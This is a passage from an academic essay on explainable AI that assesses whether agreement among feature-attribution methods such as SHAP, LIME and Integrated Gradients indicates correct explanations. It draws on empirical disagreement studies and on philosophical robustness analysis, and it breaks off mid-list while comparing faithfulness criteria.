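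Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, tested how a perturbation method's settings affect its explanations of a network that finds flooded areas in satellite radar images. The method replaces one patch of the image at a time and records how the predicted probability changes across a chosen area, such as the predicted flood. A patch counts as important if the probability falls and as disturbing if it rises. They varied the size and shape of the patches and tried five replacements, including the darkest value in the image, the average of the non-flooded areas, and the patch's own pixels in random order. These choices alone could produce contradictory heatmaps for the same prediction.

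The value used to replace part of an image is rarely neutral. In radar images, for example, calm water usually looks dark, so painting a patch of dry land with the darkest value can make it look flooded. Suppose this raises the predicted probability of flooding nearby from 0.7 to 0.8, while painting the patch with the average non-flooded value leaves it at 0.7. The patch then counts as disturbing with the darkest value and irrelevant with the average one, although both results correctly describe what the network did.

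Researchers should judge a method's sensitivity to a setting by what that setting controls. Once there are enough samples, changing their number should make no difference, so a method has failed if its explanations keep changing. A different baseline or replacement changes the question, as it does for Integrated Gradients, so agreement across such settings is welcome but not required. Schlegel and Hänsch cite work on climate models by Mamalakis and colleagues, who use several baselines because each suits a different scientific question.

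### How the prior test makes the distinctness condition redundant

The two sets of conditions overlap more than Schuster and Boge's presentation suggests. Take two methods, A and B, and two distant models, *f* and *f*′. Suppose A's explanations of the two models differ by more than δ′, as EMR-2 requires, and that A and B agree within ε′ on *f*′. Writing B's explanations after conversion to A's form, the triangle inequality gives

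*d*(A(*f*), B(*f*′)) ≥ *d*(A(*f*), A(*f*′)) − *d*(A(*f*′), B(*f*′)) > δ′ − ε′

The distinctness condition (ER-2) restricts the distance on the left side, so ER-2 follows from EMR-2 and the agreement condition if δ′ is at least σ′ + ε′. Schuster and Boge's paper does not include this derivation.

The two banks' loan models from the earlier example illustrate this. Method A gave model 1 the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If it gives model 2 the scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, its two explanations are about 0.71 apart. Method B gave model 2 the scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, which are about 0.14 from A's scores for that model. A's explanation of model 1 must therefore be at least 0.71 − 0.14 = 0.57 from B's explanation of model 2, which exceeds the σ′ of 0.5. The actual distance is 0.79.

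Only one of the methods has to pass EMR-2 for this to work. If A's explanations of the two models differ by more than 0.7, and B's explanation of each model is within 0.2 of A's, then B's explanations must differ by more than 0.3. A researcher can test one method thoroughly and apply part of the result to another method that agrees with it.

The derivation fails in several situations:

- The distance is not a metric, as with one minus the Spearman correlation.
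- The methods agree on *f* but nobody has compared them on *f*′. A broken B that ignores the model could then match A on *f* by luck.
- The tolerance is too large. If A's explanations differ by 0.15 and ε′ is 0.2, the lower bound is negative and rules nothing out.
- EMR-2 starts at a larger model distance than ER-2, which leaves the pairs of models in between uncovered.

Under the relaxed conditions, the chances of failure add up. If fewer than 5 per cent of distant pairs violate EMR-2 for A, and the methods disagree on the second model in at most 5 per cent of distant pairs, ER-2 can fail for up to 10 per cent of them.

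### Whether every method must pass first

Averaging can make a noisy method stable. In the experiment on dry beans, two KernelSHAP runs with 125 samples were 0.16 apart on average, so a single run usually fails the rerun test if δ is 0.05. If the errors are independent, two averages of 16 runs each would be about 0.16/√16 = 0.04 apart, and the averaged method would pass. Averaging several methods that each fail alone can also produce a stable result, as long as they estimate the same quantity and their errors are unrelated. Researchers should therefore apply the rerun test to the averaged result, because excluding every noisy method beforehand would discard useful evidence.

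However, averaging doesn't remove an error that all the runs share. Kindermans and colleagues found that SmoothGrad fails the constant-shift test whenever the method it averages fails.

Sensitivity to the input is a harder problem, because an explanation should sometimes change abruptly. Suppose a loan model returns the applicant's savings score for loans of up to 24 months and their age score for longer ones. Two applicants both score 1 for savings and 1 for age, but one wants a 24-month loan and the other a 25-month loan. The inputs are almost the same and both outputs are 1, but the first prediction depends on savings and the second on age. The gradients with respect to savings and age are therefore (1, 0) and (0, 1), about 1.41 apart. The gradient method fails EMR-1 here because it is faithful to the model. Requiring the two outputs to match doesn't help, since they already do.

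Smoothing would let the method pass the test. If SmoothGrad adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 months to the length of the loan, the scores become about (0.50, 0.50) and (0.46, 0.54), which are only 0.06 apart. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves more generally that, for a model whose gradient never exceeds *G* in size, the SmoothGrad explanations of two inputs a distance *r* apart are at most *rG*/(2σ) apart, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Doubling the noise halves the bound. But the smoothed scores rate savings and age as about equally important for both applicants, which is wrong for each of them.

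Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had already argued that whether explanations should be stable when the model isn't depends on their purpose. Someone debugging the model needs to see its erratic behaviour, while someone studying the phenomenon behind the data may want explanations that are more stable than the model. Schuster and Boge accept both purposes, so using a single δ for every method and every use would be a mistake.

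A strict pass mark makes most sense for repeated runs, where neither the model nor the question has changed and any difference is an error. When a method fails the input test, the researcher should first check whether the model behaves differently at the two inputs. For the two loan applicants, raising the savings score by 0.1 in both rows would show this difference, because the model's output rises for the 24-month loan and stays the same for the other.

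## How far methods agree in practice

Schuster and Boge cite a single study to show that popular methods fail the agreement condition (ER-1). They summarise it as finding that SHAP and LIME explanations rarely agree, but agreement in the study was fairly high for one kind of network on some tasks and close to zero for another kind.

### Two text classifiers

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, trained a BiLSTM (a small network that reads a text word by word in both directions) and DistilBERT (a compact transformer) on five text datasets. They explained 500 predictions per dataset with LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLift and two SHAP variants, Grad-SHAP (based on Integrated Gradients) and Deep-SHAP (based on DeepLift). They then ranked all the tokens in each text and compared the methods' rankings using Kendall's τ, which averages 0 for random rankings.

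Leaving out the comparisons of Integrated Gradients and DeepLift with their own SHAP variants, the average τ was 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. Averaging the published figures by dataset gives a more detailed picture:

| Dataset | Task | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Is the film review positive? | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| SST-2 | Is the film review positive? | 0.66 | 0.10 |
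| MNLI | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Quora | Do two questions mean the same? | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| SNLI | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | 0.22 | 0.10 |

On film reviews, LIME and Grad-SHAP had a τ of 0.65 (IMDb) and 0.50 (SST-2) for the BiLSTM, so "rarely agree" is a poor description of those results. For DistilBERT, τ was only 0.09 and 0.24. Neely and colleagues also conclude that methods agree less about pairs of texts than about single texts, but these averages show that pattern only for the BiLSTM.

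They left out the comparisons with the SHAP variants because the methods are so similar. Yet these pairs come closest to sharing a goal, as Schuster and Boge require. Their average τ is 0.77 for the BiLSTM and 0.50 for DistilBERT. Grad-SHAP estimates the Integrated Gradients formula from random points between the baseline and the text, so if both methods used the same baseline, nearly all the difference between their results would be sampling error. That error would be large for DistilBERT, where the two methods' average τ was only 0.48. Some of the disagreement between the other methods could then be noise too, and rerunning each method on the same text would show how much.

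Neely and colleagues also compared the five methods with attention weights, which control how much a network draws on each part of a text, and found an average τ of 0.17. This result is weak evidence against any method, because a word can receive a lot of attention without changing the output much. Training the BiLSTM with equal, fixed attention weights changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point on every dataset, so the learned weights may have mattered little.

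Schuster and Boge write that comparisons of this kind presuppose their criterion of explanatory robustness. But Neely and colleagues use their own comparison to argue against judging methods by agreement, partly because several different rankings may be equally faithful to the same model.

### Tables, news and photographs

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on more varied data. On the COMPAS data, the gradient methods fell into two groups. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which both measure sensitivity, consistently agreed with each other, as did Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, which both measure contribution. Each method disagreed strongly with both methods in the other group.

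Sampling noise probably isn't the main cause of the disagreement. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, and on COMPAS they ran KernelSHAP on all 128 combinations of the seven features.

They found more disagreement on the German Credit data, which has 20 features, and still more on news texts. They suggest that disagreement may worsen with more features. Part of this trend is due to chance, because the expected rank agreement between random rankings falls from 0.14 with seven features to 0.05 with 20.

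For the news texts, the comparison covered each method's top 11 words, a quarter of the average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, but random rankings would average only about 0.02. Plain gradients and Gradient × Input shared 61 per cent of their top words, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.48, which is far from severe disagreement.

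Thackshanaramana also found that explanations agreed less when there were more features, though he compared them across models rather than methods. He measured agreement by rank correlation, which averages 0 by chance for any number of features, so a change in chance agreement doesn't explain the drop. But the correlation between agreement and the number of features was weak, at −0.25, and accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in agreement.

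Agreement also depends on the type of model. Krishna and colleagues found that methods disagreed at least as much about a neural network as about a logistic regression, and they suggest that complex models are harder to approximate. For gradient methods, the reason is simpler. A linear formula has the same gradient everywhere, so averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input or along a path from a baseline changes nothing. A neural network's gradient can change from point to point, so these averages can differ.

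LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on photographs, where both scored superpixels, but not on the news texts. On the texts, LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was between 0.4 and 0.6, while KernelSHAP's was between 0.2 and 0.4.

### News summaries

Aswani and Shetty compared four explanation methods on two language models that write summaries, and found that LIME was the outlier. They used each method to rank the sentences of an article by their influence on the summary, for 500 BBC articles (the XSum dataset) and 500 from CNN and the Daily Mail.

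| Methods compared | Rank correlation, BBC | Rank correlation, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and DeepLift | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Attention and Gradient SHAP | not stated | 0.44 |
| LIME and Gradient SHAP | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| LIME and attention | 0.10 | not stated |

Neely and colleagues call Gradient SHAP "Grad-SHAP". Aswani and Shetty attribute the lower agreement on CNN and Daily Mail articles to the articles' greater length and complexity, but they used a different summarizer for each dataset, so the lower agreement could also be due to the model.

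Aswani and Shetty's other measures make agreement look higher than it is. For CNN and the Daily Mail, most pairs of methods put between 56 and 66 per cent of sentence pairs in the same order, which they call a general level of consistency. Random rankings would agree on 50 per cent, so agreement corrected for chance is only 0.12 to 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

One proposed remedy, explaining each group of related sentences separately, raised the overlap between the top four sentences chosen by attention and Gradient SHAP from 0.33 to 0.67 on CNN and Daily Mail articles. But small groups inflate overlap. Rank correlation, which they don't inflate in the same way, did not improve, and for attention and DeepLift on the BBC articles it fell from 0.64 to 0.43.

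These results also do not extend to every way of explaining a language model. Both text studies compare scores for words or sentences, not circuits, which are the small parts of a network that researchers identify as producing a particular behaviour.

### Hospital patients

In *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) used records from Australian hospitals to predict whether an adult patient would deteriorate within eight hours and, in a separate task, whether a child would return to hospital within 30 days. They explained a neural network with SHAP and with deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer. They also applied SHAP to an XGBoost model.

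| Share of patients for whom all explanations matched | Deterioration | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Most important feature | 84% | 55% |
| Top two features, in any order | 20% | under 1% |
| Top three features | under 3% | not stated |

These figures appear to combine explanations of the neural network and XGBoost, so a mismatch may reflect a difference between the models. When Brankovic and colleagues counted features derived from the same vital sign as a match, such as the minimum and the average oxygen level, agreement on the top feature fell from 84 to 82 per cent. It should not have fallen if both figures cover the same patients, because every exact match is also a match by vital sign.

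The lists of top features for all patients allow a cleaner comparison, because there SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition explained the same network. For deterioration, both methods listed the same five features, though only two were in the same position. Two random top-five lists drawn from the 20 available features would contain the same features once in 15,504 times. For readmission, the methods shared three of five. These lists come from a single training run, but they suggest much better agreement about the model as a whole than the patient-level figures do.

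### How many of these results test the criterion

A failure of agreement counts against an explanation only if the methods had the same goal, and a success counts for little unless it exceeds chance. None of these studies meets both requirements throughout:

| Study | Did all methods explain one model? | Did they share a narrow goal? | Did the study report chance agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neely and colleagues | Yes | Nearly, for the two pairs left out of the averages | No, but τ averages 0 by chance |
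| Krishna and colleagues | Yes | Nearly, for a few pairs, such as LIME and KernelSHAP on superpixels | No |
| Aswani and Shetty | Yes, for each dataset | No | No |
| Brankovic and colleagues | Only in the lists for all patients | No | No |
| Kathirgamanathan and colleagues | Yes | Partly | No, they compared plots by eye |

In the newest of these studies, from 2026, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues report that TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME sometimes assigned different directions or sizes of importance to the same range of values in one forest. They attribute this to the methods' different assumptions, so it is again unclear whether the criterion should apply.

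The pairs of methods with the most similar goals mostly agreed well, except on DistilBERT. So the evidence that methods with the same goal disagree is weaker than the literature's term "disagreement problem" suggests. None of the five studies tests the distinctness condition (ER-2), because none measured how much two models differed and then checked whether different methods' explanations of them differed correspondingly.

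### What practitioners do when methods conflict

Conflicts between methods are a practical problem for the people who use them, even when the methods have different goals. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreement between them.

In a separate survey, 25 researchers and engineers each saw five pairs of explanations for a neural network trained on COMPAS. They said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68 per cent of cases. According to the paper's appendix, Krishna and colleagues had chosen, for each pair of methods, the defendant whose explanations had the highest rank correlation, so explanations for a typical defendant might have disagreed more.

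When participants saw a disagreement, they could choose either explanation or answer "it depends", and they gave the latter answer 38 per cent of the time. They chose KernelSHAP in 67 per cent of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient × Input in 7 per cent. The most common reasons they gave for their choices were that a method had a better theory or a newer paper (33 per cent), that its explanation matched their intuition (32 per cent), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23 per cent).

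Judging explanations by intuition is risky because an explanation can look wrong when the problem is in the model. One participant noticed that Gradient × Input assigned importance only to sensitive features such as age and race, and took this as a possible sign of biased data. Someone who rejected the explanation as implausible would have missed this possible bias.

Fourteen participants said they met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them followed personal rules, such as using the method with the best-documented software. Five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues' often-repeated figure of 86 per cent combines the first two groups, 12 of the 14 people.

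### Choosing a convenient explanation

A company that wants to hide something can exploit the same freedom. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies this for explanations that tell a person what change would have reversed a decision. Under its definition, the provider must specify the models, the methods and a rule for ranking the explanations. An explanation is cherry-picked if it does not rank first under the provider's true rule.

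In one example, a lender rejects a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The model would have accepted her if she had earned €28,000 and been a man. It would also have accepted her at 31 with a permanent job and an income of €26,000. A rule that minimises the number of changed features selects the first explanation, which changes two features rather than three, while a rule that minimises the distance after rescaling each feature selects the second, with a distance of 1.02 rather than 1.04. A lender who has seen both explanations can announce the distance rule afterwards and never mention gender.

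Hinns and colleagues report that cherry-picked explanations can be hard to identify even with full access to the explanation procedure, because cherry-picking often changes an explanation's quality by less than the normal variation among valid explanations. They recommend using standardised, reproducible procedures rather than trying to detect manipulation later.

Their experiments concern counterfactual explanations, but attribution methods offer similar choices, and requiring agreement doesn't remove them. Six methods form 15 pairs. If the methods were unrelated and each pair had an independent 5 per cent chance of falling within the tolerance, at least one pair would agree 54 per cent of the time. The pairs aren't independent, so this figure is rough, but a bank could still report only the pair that agreed and call its explanation robust. To prevent this, the bank would have to name the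 methods and the tolerance in advance and publish every comparison.

### Training a model so that explanations agree

Instead of choosing among conflicting explanations, Schwarzschild and colleagues change the model so that the explanations conflict less. They add a reward for agreement to the quantity that training minimises:

*L* = (1 − *w*)*T* − *w*(*us* + (1 − *u*)*p*)

*T* is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. The Spearman correlation *s* and the Pearson correlation *p* compare the plain gradient's scores with those of Integrated Gradients. The weight *w* sets the importance of agreement, and *u* divides that weight between the two correlations. The paper prints a plus sign before *w*, presumably a misprint, because a plus would penalise agreement. The ranks used to compute *s* change in jumps, which standard training can't handle, so Schwarzschild and colleagues replace them with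 a smooth approximation.

They trained small neural networks on three tabular datasets (bank marketing, Californian housing and electricity), each with six or seven features. On the housing data with *w* at 0.5, the share of feature pairs that the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients ranked in the same order rose from 87 to 96 per cent on new cases. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, the share rose from 56 to 79 per cent. Corrected for the 50 per cent agreement expected by chance, the increase is from 0.12 to 0.58. The method lowered accuracy on the electricity data by less than two percentage points, and the networks remained more accurate than linear models on all three datasets.

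Schwarzschild and colleagues added columns of random numbers to the data to test whether agreement had risen because the explanations had become uninformative. LIME put at least one of these columns among its top five features for 11.8 per cent of electricity cases after ordinary training and 9.1 per cent after training for agreement. Random rankings would have done so more than 98 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the explanations still distinguish useful features from useless ones, but it doesn't show whether they divide credit correctly among the useful ones.

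The training also made the networks more nearly linear, but when Schwarzschild and colleagues made other networks more linear by penalising large weights, agreement hardly improved. This may be because the two methods can disagree even on a linear model. For *f* = *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ at the input (4, 1), the gradient is (1, 2), but Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives (4, 2), so the methods rank the features in opposite orders. A network could satisfy the training objective more easily by relying on a single feature, since both methods would then put that feature far above the rest, and the random columns would not reveal this.

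After such training, agreement between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients is weak evidence that either explanation is right, because the training optimized for that agreement. Agreement between LIME and SmoothGrad is more informative because neither method was part of the training objective. In both cases, the explanations apply only to the retrained model, so a bank can't use them to explain decisions it made with the old one.

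### Merging several explanations

Merging combines the models' explanations into one without changing the models. According to Aswani and Shetty, Roy and colleagues combined LIME and SHAP explanations of models that predict software defects, giving more weight to the features that both methods had in common.

*Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) merges explanations of three models: a random forest, a neural network and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar known cases. It then measures robustness. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) tests three methods for neural networks on eight tabular datasets. It defines robustness as giving consistent explanations for similar inputs, which is the prior test of a single method (EMR-1) rather than agreement between methods.

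*Beyond single-model XAI* uses a robustness score under which a merged explanation can't score higher than the individual methods, so merging can't repair explanations that are all unstable. The paper also compares how often explanations count as robust when the three models make the same prediction and when they don't. This comparison tests whether robustness indicates agreement between models, not whether several methods agree about one model.

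Researchers who merge several methods' explanations into one can test agreement only against an explanation they left out of the merge. Comparing the merged explanation with the methods that went into it is misleading, because it can seem to agree well with each of them even when they don't agree with each other. If two methods' scores are uncorrelated and have equal variance, their average has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each method's scores.

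A fairer test is to divide the methods into two groups, merge the explanations within each group and compare the results. Suppose the scores from four methods have the same variance and every two methods have a correlation *r* of 0.3. If the methods are split into two pairs and the scores are averaged within each pair, the two averages have a correlation of 2*r*/(1 + *r*), or 0.46. This increase is genuine if the methods estimate the same quantity with independent errors.

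If the methods measure different things, merging their scores can produce a number that measures neither. In the earlier example of a model that used only savings, SHAP with marginal filling gave savings 1 and age 0, while conditional filling gave them 0.6 and 0.4. The average, 0.8 for savings and 0.2 for age, gives age credit although the model ignores it, and understates how much information age carries about the prediction.

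## What agreement shows about correctness

Several methods can agree closely on a wrong explanation. Schuster and Boge take their reason for trusting agreement from robustness analysis, in which researchers check whether different approaches give the same scientific result.

### Independent lies

Every mathematical model of a population makes simplifications known to be false, so a result may come from a simplification rather than the biology. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) proposed building several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," and he called a result a robust theorem if all the models led to similar versions of it.

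One of Levins's examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. Two of his models supported it, but both calculated the best possible population and ignored genetics. Levins noticed this shared gap and added a third model with explicit genes, which also supported the claim.

Levins also gave an example of a result that fails. In the standard equation for limited growth, populations that breed faster have a smaller average size. A different model, with many predators and prey, gives the same result. Levins still rejected it because both derivations depended on the same artificial feature, that a high breeding rate also made overgrown populations crash faster. Adding outside predation to the growth equation reverses the result. If the environment can hold 1,000 animals and predators remove a tenth of the population per unit of time,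 the population settles at 500 with a breeding rate of 0.2 and at 800 with a rate of 0.5.

In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, Orzack and Sober (1993) replied that the bearing of robustness on truth is "highly problematic". Whatever all the models imply must be true if at least one of them is true, but if every model is false, the shared implication may be false too. In *Going Outside the Model*, Bycroft (2010) reads their main criticism as a question about independence, namely how anyone can ensure that the models don't share the same fault. He defends a fallible form of robustness analysis that draws on experimental science.

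Another complaint about Levins's method is that comparing models adds no new observations. This is less of a problem for explanation methods. LIME runs the trained classifier and Integrated Gradients computes its gradients, so their outputs are closer to instrument readings than to theoretical derivations. The question about independence still fully applies to them, though.

Later accounts rely on different premises. Kent Staley's *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims* (2004), which Schuster and Boge cite, separates the strength of evidence from its security. LIME's evidence that loan length mattered depends on the assumption that its altered rows are realistic enough. If they aren't, a version of TreeSHAP that doesn't create such rows may still support the conclusion. The premise here is that the two methods' assumptions don't fail together.

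In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach (2018) proposed that a further method is usefully different if it can rule out a rival explanation of the result that the earlier methods left open. Suppose Grad-CAM highlights a bird's head. One rival explanation is that its coarse grid has spread a response to the nearby sky over the head. Integrated Gradients has no such grid, so its agreement counts against this rival. Another is that the head is highlighted only because it is bright. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline both multiply by brightness, so agreement between them doesn't rule this out. Schupbach's account requires researchers to think of the right rivals. In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) examines the account's limits when the different means of reaching a result are models.

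Koray Karaca (2022) distinguishes the robustness of a result across procedures from the robustness of a single procedure. Schuster and Boge note that this resembles their own distinction between agreement among methods and the prior test of each method. The prior test rests on the premise that a procedure with consistent results is more trustworthy than an erratic one, but consistent results can still be wrong.

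### How much a second method adds

Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that the loan model relies on savings and that it doesn't. Each explanation method names savings with a probability of 0.8 if the model relies on it and 0.3 if it doesn't. If one method names savings, the probability that the model relies on it rises to

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

If another method also names savings and makes its mistakes independently, we multiply by 0.8 and 0.3 again, and the probability rises to about 0.88. If the other method merely copies the first, its result was already certain from the first, and the probability stays at 0.73. If it copies the first half of the time and works independently otherwise, the probability is about 0.79.

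Philosophers apply the same requirement to derivations. According to *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, robustness has no benefit if the models' extra assumptions share false content that is responsible for the result.

Copying is an extreme case. More realistically, a fault might occasionally affect every method at once. Suppose that when the model doesn't rely on savings, a fault has a 0.1 probability of making every method name savings anyway. Without the fault, each method independently names savings with a probability of about 0.22, so each method's overall error rate is still 0.3.

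| Methods that all name savings | Independent mistakes | Pure copies | Occasional shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

In the last column, the probability eventually falls as more methods agree. When the model does use a feature, each method has a 20 per cent chance of missing it, so ten methods without a shared fault would rarely all detect it, whereas a shared fault guarantees that they all agree. The fall depends on the misses being independent. If methods tended to miss the same features, the probability could level off instead.

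The calculation also shows why a method's output must depend on the model. If a method names savings with a probability of 0.8 whether or not the model uses it, its output leaves the probability that the model uses savings at 0.5. Agreement among any number of such methods leaves it there too. The distinctness condition and the randomisation test are meant to exclude these methods.

### Methods that share their mistakes

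Some methods with different names compute the same quantity. Sarpong and Commey list several such equivalences, including one between LRP-ε and Gradient × Input. LRP-ε is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation in which a small constant, ε, prevents division by zero. The two methods give the same scores on a bias-free ReLU network, whose units have no constant terms and output either their weighted sum or zero.

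A network with one hidden unit shows why. The unit outputs *h* = max(0, 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂), and the network outputs 5*h*. For the input (2, 1), *h* is 6 − 2 = 4 and the network's output is 20. LRP-ε divides the 20 between the inputs in proportion to their contributions to *h*, so *x*₁ gets 20 × 6/4 = 30 and *x*₂ gets 20 × (−2)/4 = −10. The gradient is (15, −10), and multiplying it by the input also gives 30 and −10. The two methods agree because the division by *h* in LRP-ε cancels the *h* in the output 5*h*, leaving each input multiplied by the weights along its path. The same cancellation happens at every layer of a deeper network.

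Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 30 and −10 as well. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, so the gradient stays the same from the baseline to the input, and averaging it changes nothing. DeepLift with a baseline of zero also gives these scores under its Rescale rule, which Sarpong and Commey link to Integrated Gradients more generally. A researcher who counted the four methods as independent would calculate a 0.98 probability that the model relies on a feature they all identify. The correct figure is 0.73, because the four methods produce the same scores and together provide no more evidence than one.

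Real networks usually have constant terms, so the match is rarely exact. But the methods remain closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than one might assume from their different names.

Methods can also share a mistake without being equivalent. Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant because he has no savings. Gradient × Input gives savings an attribution of zero, as it does with black pixels. Integrated Gradients, DeepLift and SHAP do the same if their baseline is zero, so all four methods agree that savings had no effect. If the baseline were the average applicant, all but Gradient × Input would show that his lack of savings lowered his score.

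LIME and KernelSHAP can also both produce unrealistic altered rows, which a lender could exploit. Suppose the lender's model checks whether a row looks like a real applicant, then uses age for realistic rows and savings for all others. Both methods could report savings, although the model uses age for every real applicant. Drawing more samples would bring the two methods' results closer together without correcting either.

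Researchers should choose methods that differ in their baselines, their use of altered inputs and whether they read the network's internals. This partly conflicts with the requirement that the methods share a goal, since changing the baseline can also change the question.

### Right about the model, wrong about the world

Agreement shows only that the methods give compatible descriptions of what the model has learned. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues warn users of their interface that it doesn't mean the model is correct, fair or causally valid. For example, if a model relied on the ventilation hum in Madabushi and colleagues' chicken recordings, methods that agreed the hum mattered to the model would be right, even though the hum has nothing to do with disease.

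Suppressor variables make this distinction harder to keep in view. A suppressor is a feature that is unrelated to the thing being predicted but helps a model cancel noise in another feature. Suppose that what people have saved from their own income predicts whether they repay a loan, and that inheritances have nothing to do with repayment. The bank records only total savings and inheritances. A good model can subtract one from the other:

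score = total savings − inheritance

For an applicant with total savings of 8,000 marks, including an inheritance of 3,000, the score is 5,000. With a baseline of zero, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all attribute 8,000 to total savings and −3,000 to inheritance. They agree and describe the model correctly, but a reader might conclude that people who inherit money are less likely to repay, which is false.

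Changing the filling rule doesn't solve the problem. Suppose own savings and inheritances are independent and vary equally, and both are measured in standard deviations from the average. An applicant whose own savings are 1 above average and whose inheritance is average has a score of 1. SHAP with conditional filling attributes 0.25 of that score to inheritance, because knowing the inheritance makes total savings easier to interpret.

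In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming and colleagues analysed a two-feature classification problem of this kind. They showed mathematically that most of the methods they studied give the suppressor some importance when the noise in the two features is correlated. Adding more of these methods would increase the agreement without correcting the misreading.

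Agreement across models doesn't remove the risk either. Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score based on how closely several models' SHAP rankings match for one case. When the score from four models was above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89.2 per cent of the time, compared with 34.1 per cent when the score was below 0.5. He recommends reporting high-scoring explanations "with confidence". But he tests whether agreement among four models predicts agreement with a fifth. If all five models subtract inheritances, the score can be high and readers can still draw the wrong conclusion about repayment.

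### Tests against known explanations

Judging whether error rates like 0.8 and 0.3 are realistic requires cases in which the correct explanation is known. The simplest method is to generate data from a rule, train a model on the data and check whether the explanations name the features in the rule. *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification* (2021) tested SHAP and LIME on designed datasets. Explanations scored better when the classifier was more accurate, and SHAP did worse on more complex datasets.

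The link with accuracy may have little to do with the explanation methods. An inaccurate classifier has probably not learned the rule, so a faithful explanation of it should name features other than those in the rule. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that a network trained on artificial data may not use the intended features. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) shows a case where the planted scores rate a feature as unimportant for one group of points, although the model uses it to separate that group from its neighbours. *OpenXAI* (2022) tries to prevent such mismatches by using artificial data with independent features and clearly defined feature weights for each group of points.

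Other researchers control the model more directly:

- Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, modified existing datasets to create known attributions. They found deficiencies in heatmaps, in attention weights and in rationales, which are parts of a text that a model selects as its evidence.
- Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained models so that the relative importance of a feature was known, then compared attributions between pairs of models and pairs of inputs. Some methods were more likely than others to give too much importance to features that mattered little.
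- *AttributionLab* uses networks assembled from specified parts, so researchers know which features the network uses because they designed it that way.

None of these studies appears to test whether an explanation is more likely to be correct when several methods agree on it. *Towards Aggregating Weighted Feature Attributions* (2019) comes closer. Its method, AVA, combines attributions from several influential training cases rather than from several methods. On every dataset tested, AVA recovered at least as many features from a list of important ones as SHAP or Integrated Gradients did alone. However, the list came from a decision tree, while the explanations were of a neural network.

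The studies Schuster and Boge cite show only that failing their criteria damages trust. They acknowledge that they leave it to future work to test how strongly passing the criteria correlates with correct explanations, using benchmarks where a correct explanation is known.

Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Suppose a researcher builds models that use 100 of their 200 features, and applies two methods with the error rates from before. Each method names 80 used features and 30 unused ones, so 73 per cent of the features it names are correct. If the methods' correct and mistaken choices are independent, they both name 64 used features and nine unused ones, so 88 per cent of the features they agree on are correct. But if they share 25 mistakes instead of nine, only 64 of the 89 features they agree on are correct, or 72 per cent, which is slightly worse than using one method.

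The researcher would also have to compare features with similar effects on the output. Any method can easily find a feature that dominates the output, so methods would tend to agree on it and be right. Agreement might then seem to predict correctness even though it adds little to the effect size that each method already measures. The result would also apply most directly to the models tested. Methods that make different mistakes on small designed networks could still make the same mistakes on a large image classifier.

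### Disputes over what counts as correct

Even for a fully known model, researchers must decide what a correct explanation has to get right. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three common criteria:

- Sufficiency keeps only the features that the explanation names and measures how far the model's score falls. A smaller fall is better.
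- Comprehensiveness removes those features and keeps the rest. A larger fall is better.
- Infidelity changes the input in various ways and measures the squared gap between the change in the score that the attributions predict and the actual change. A smaller gap is better.

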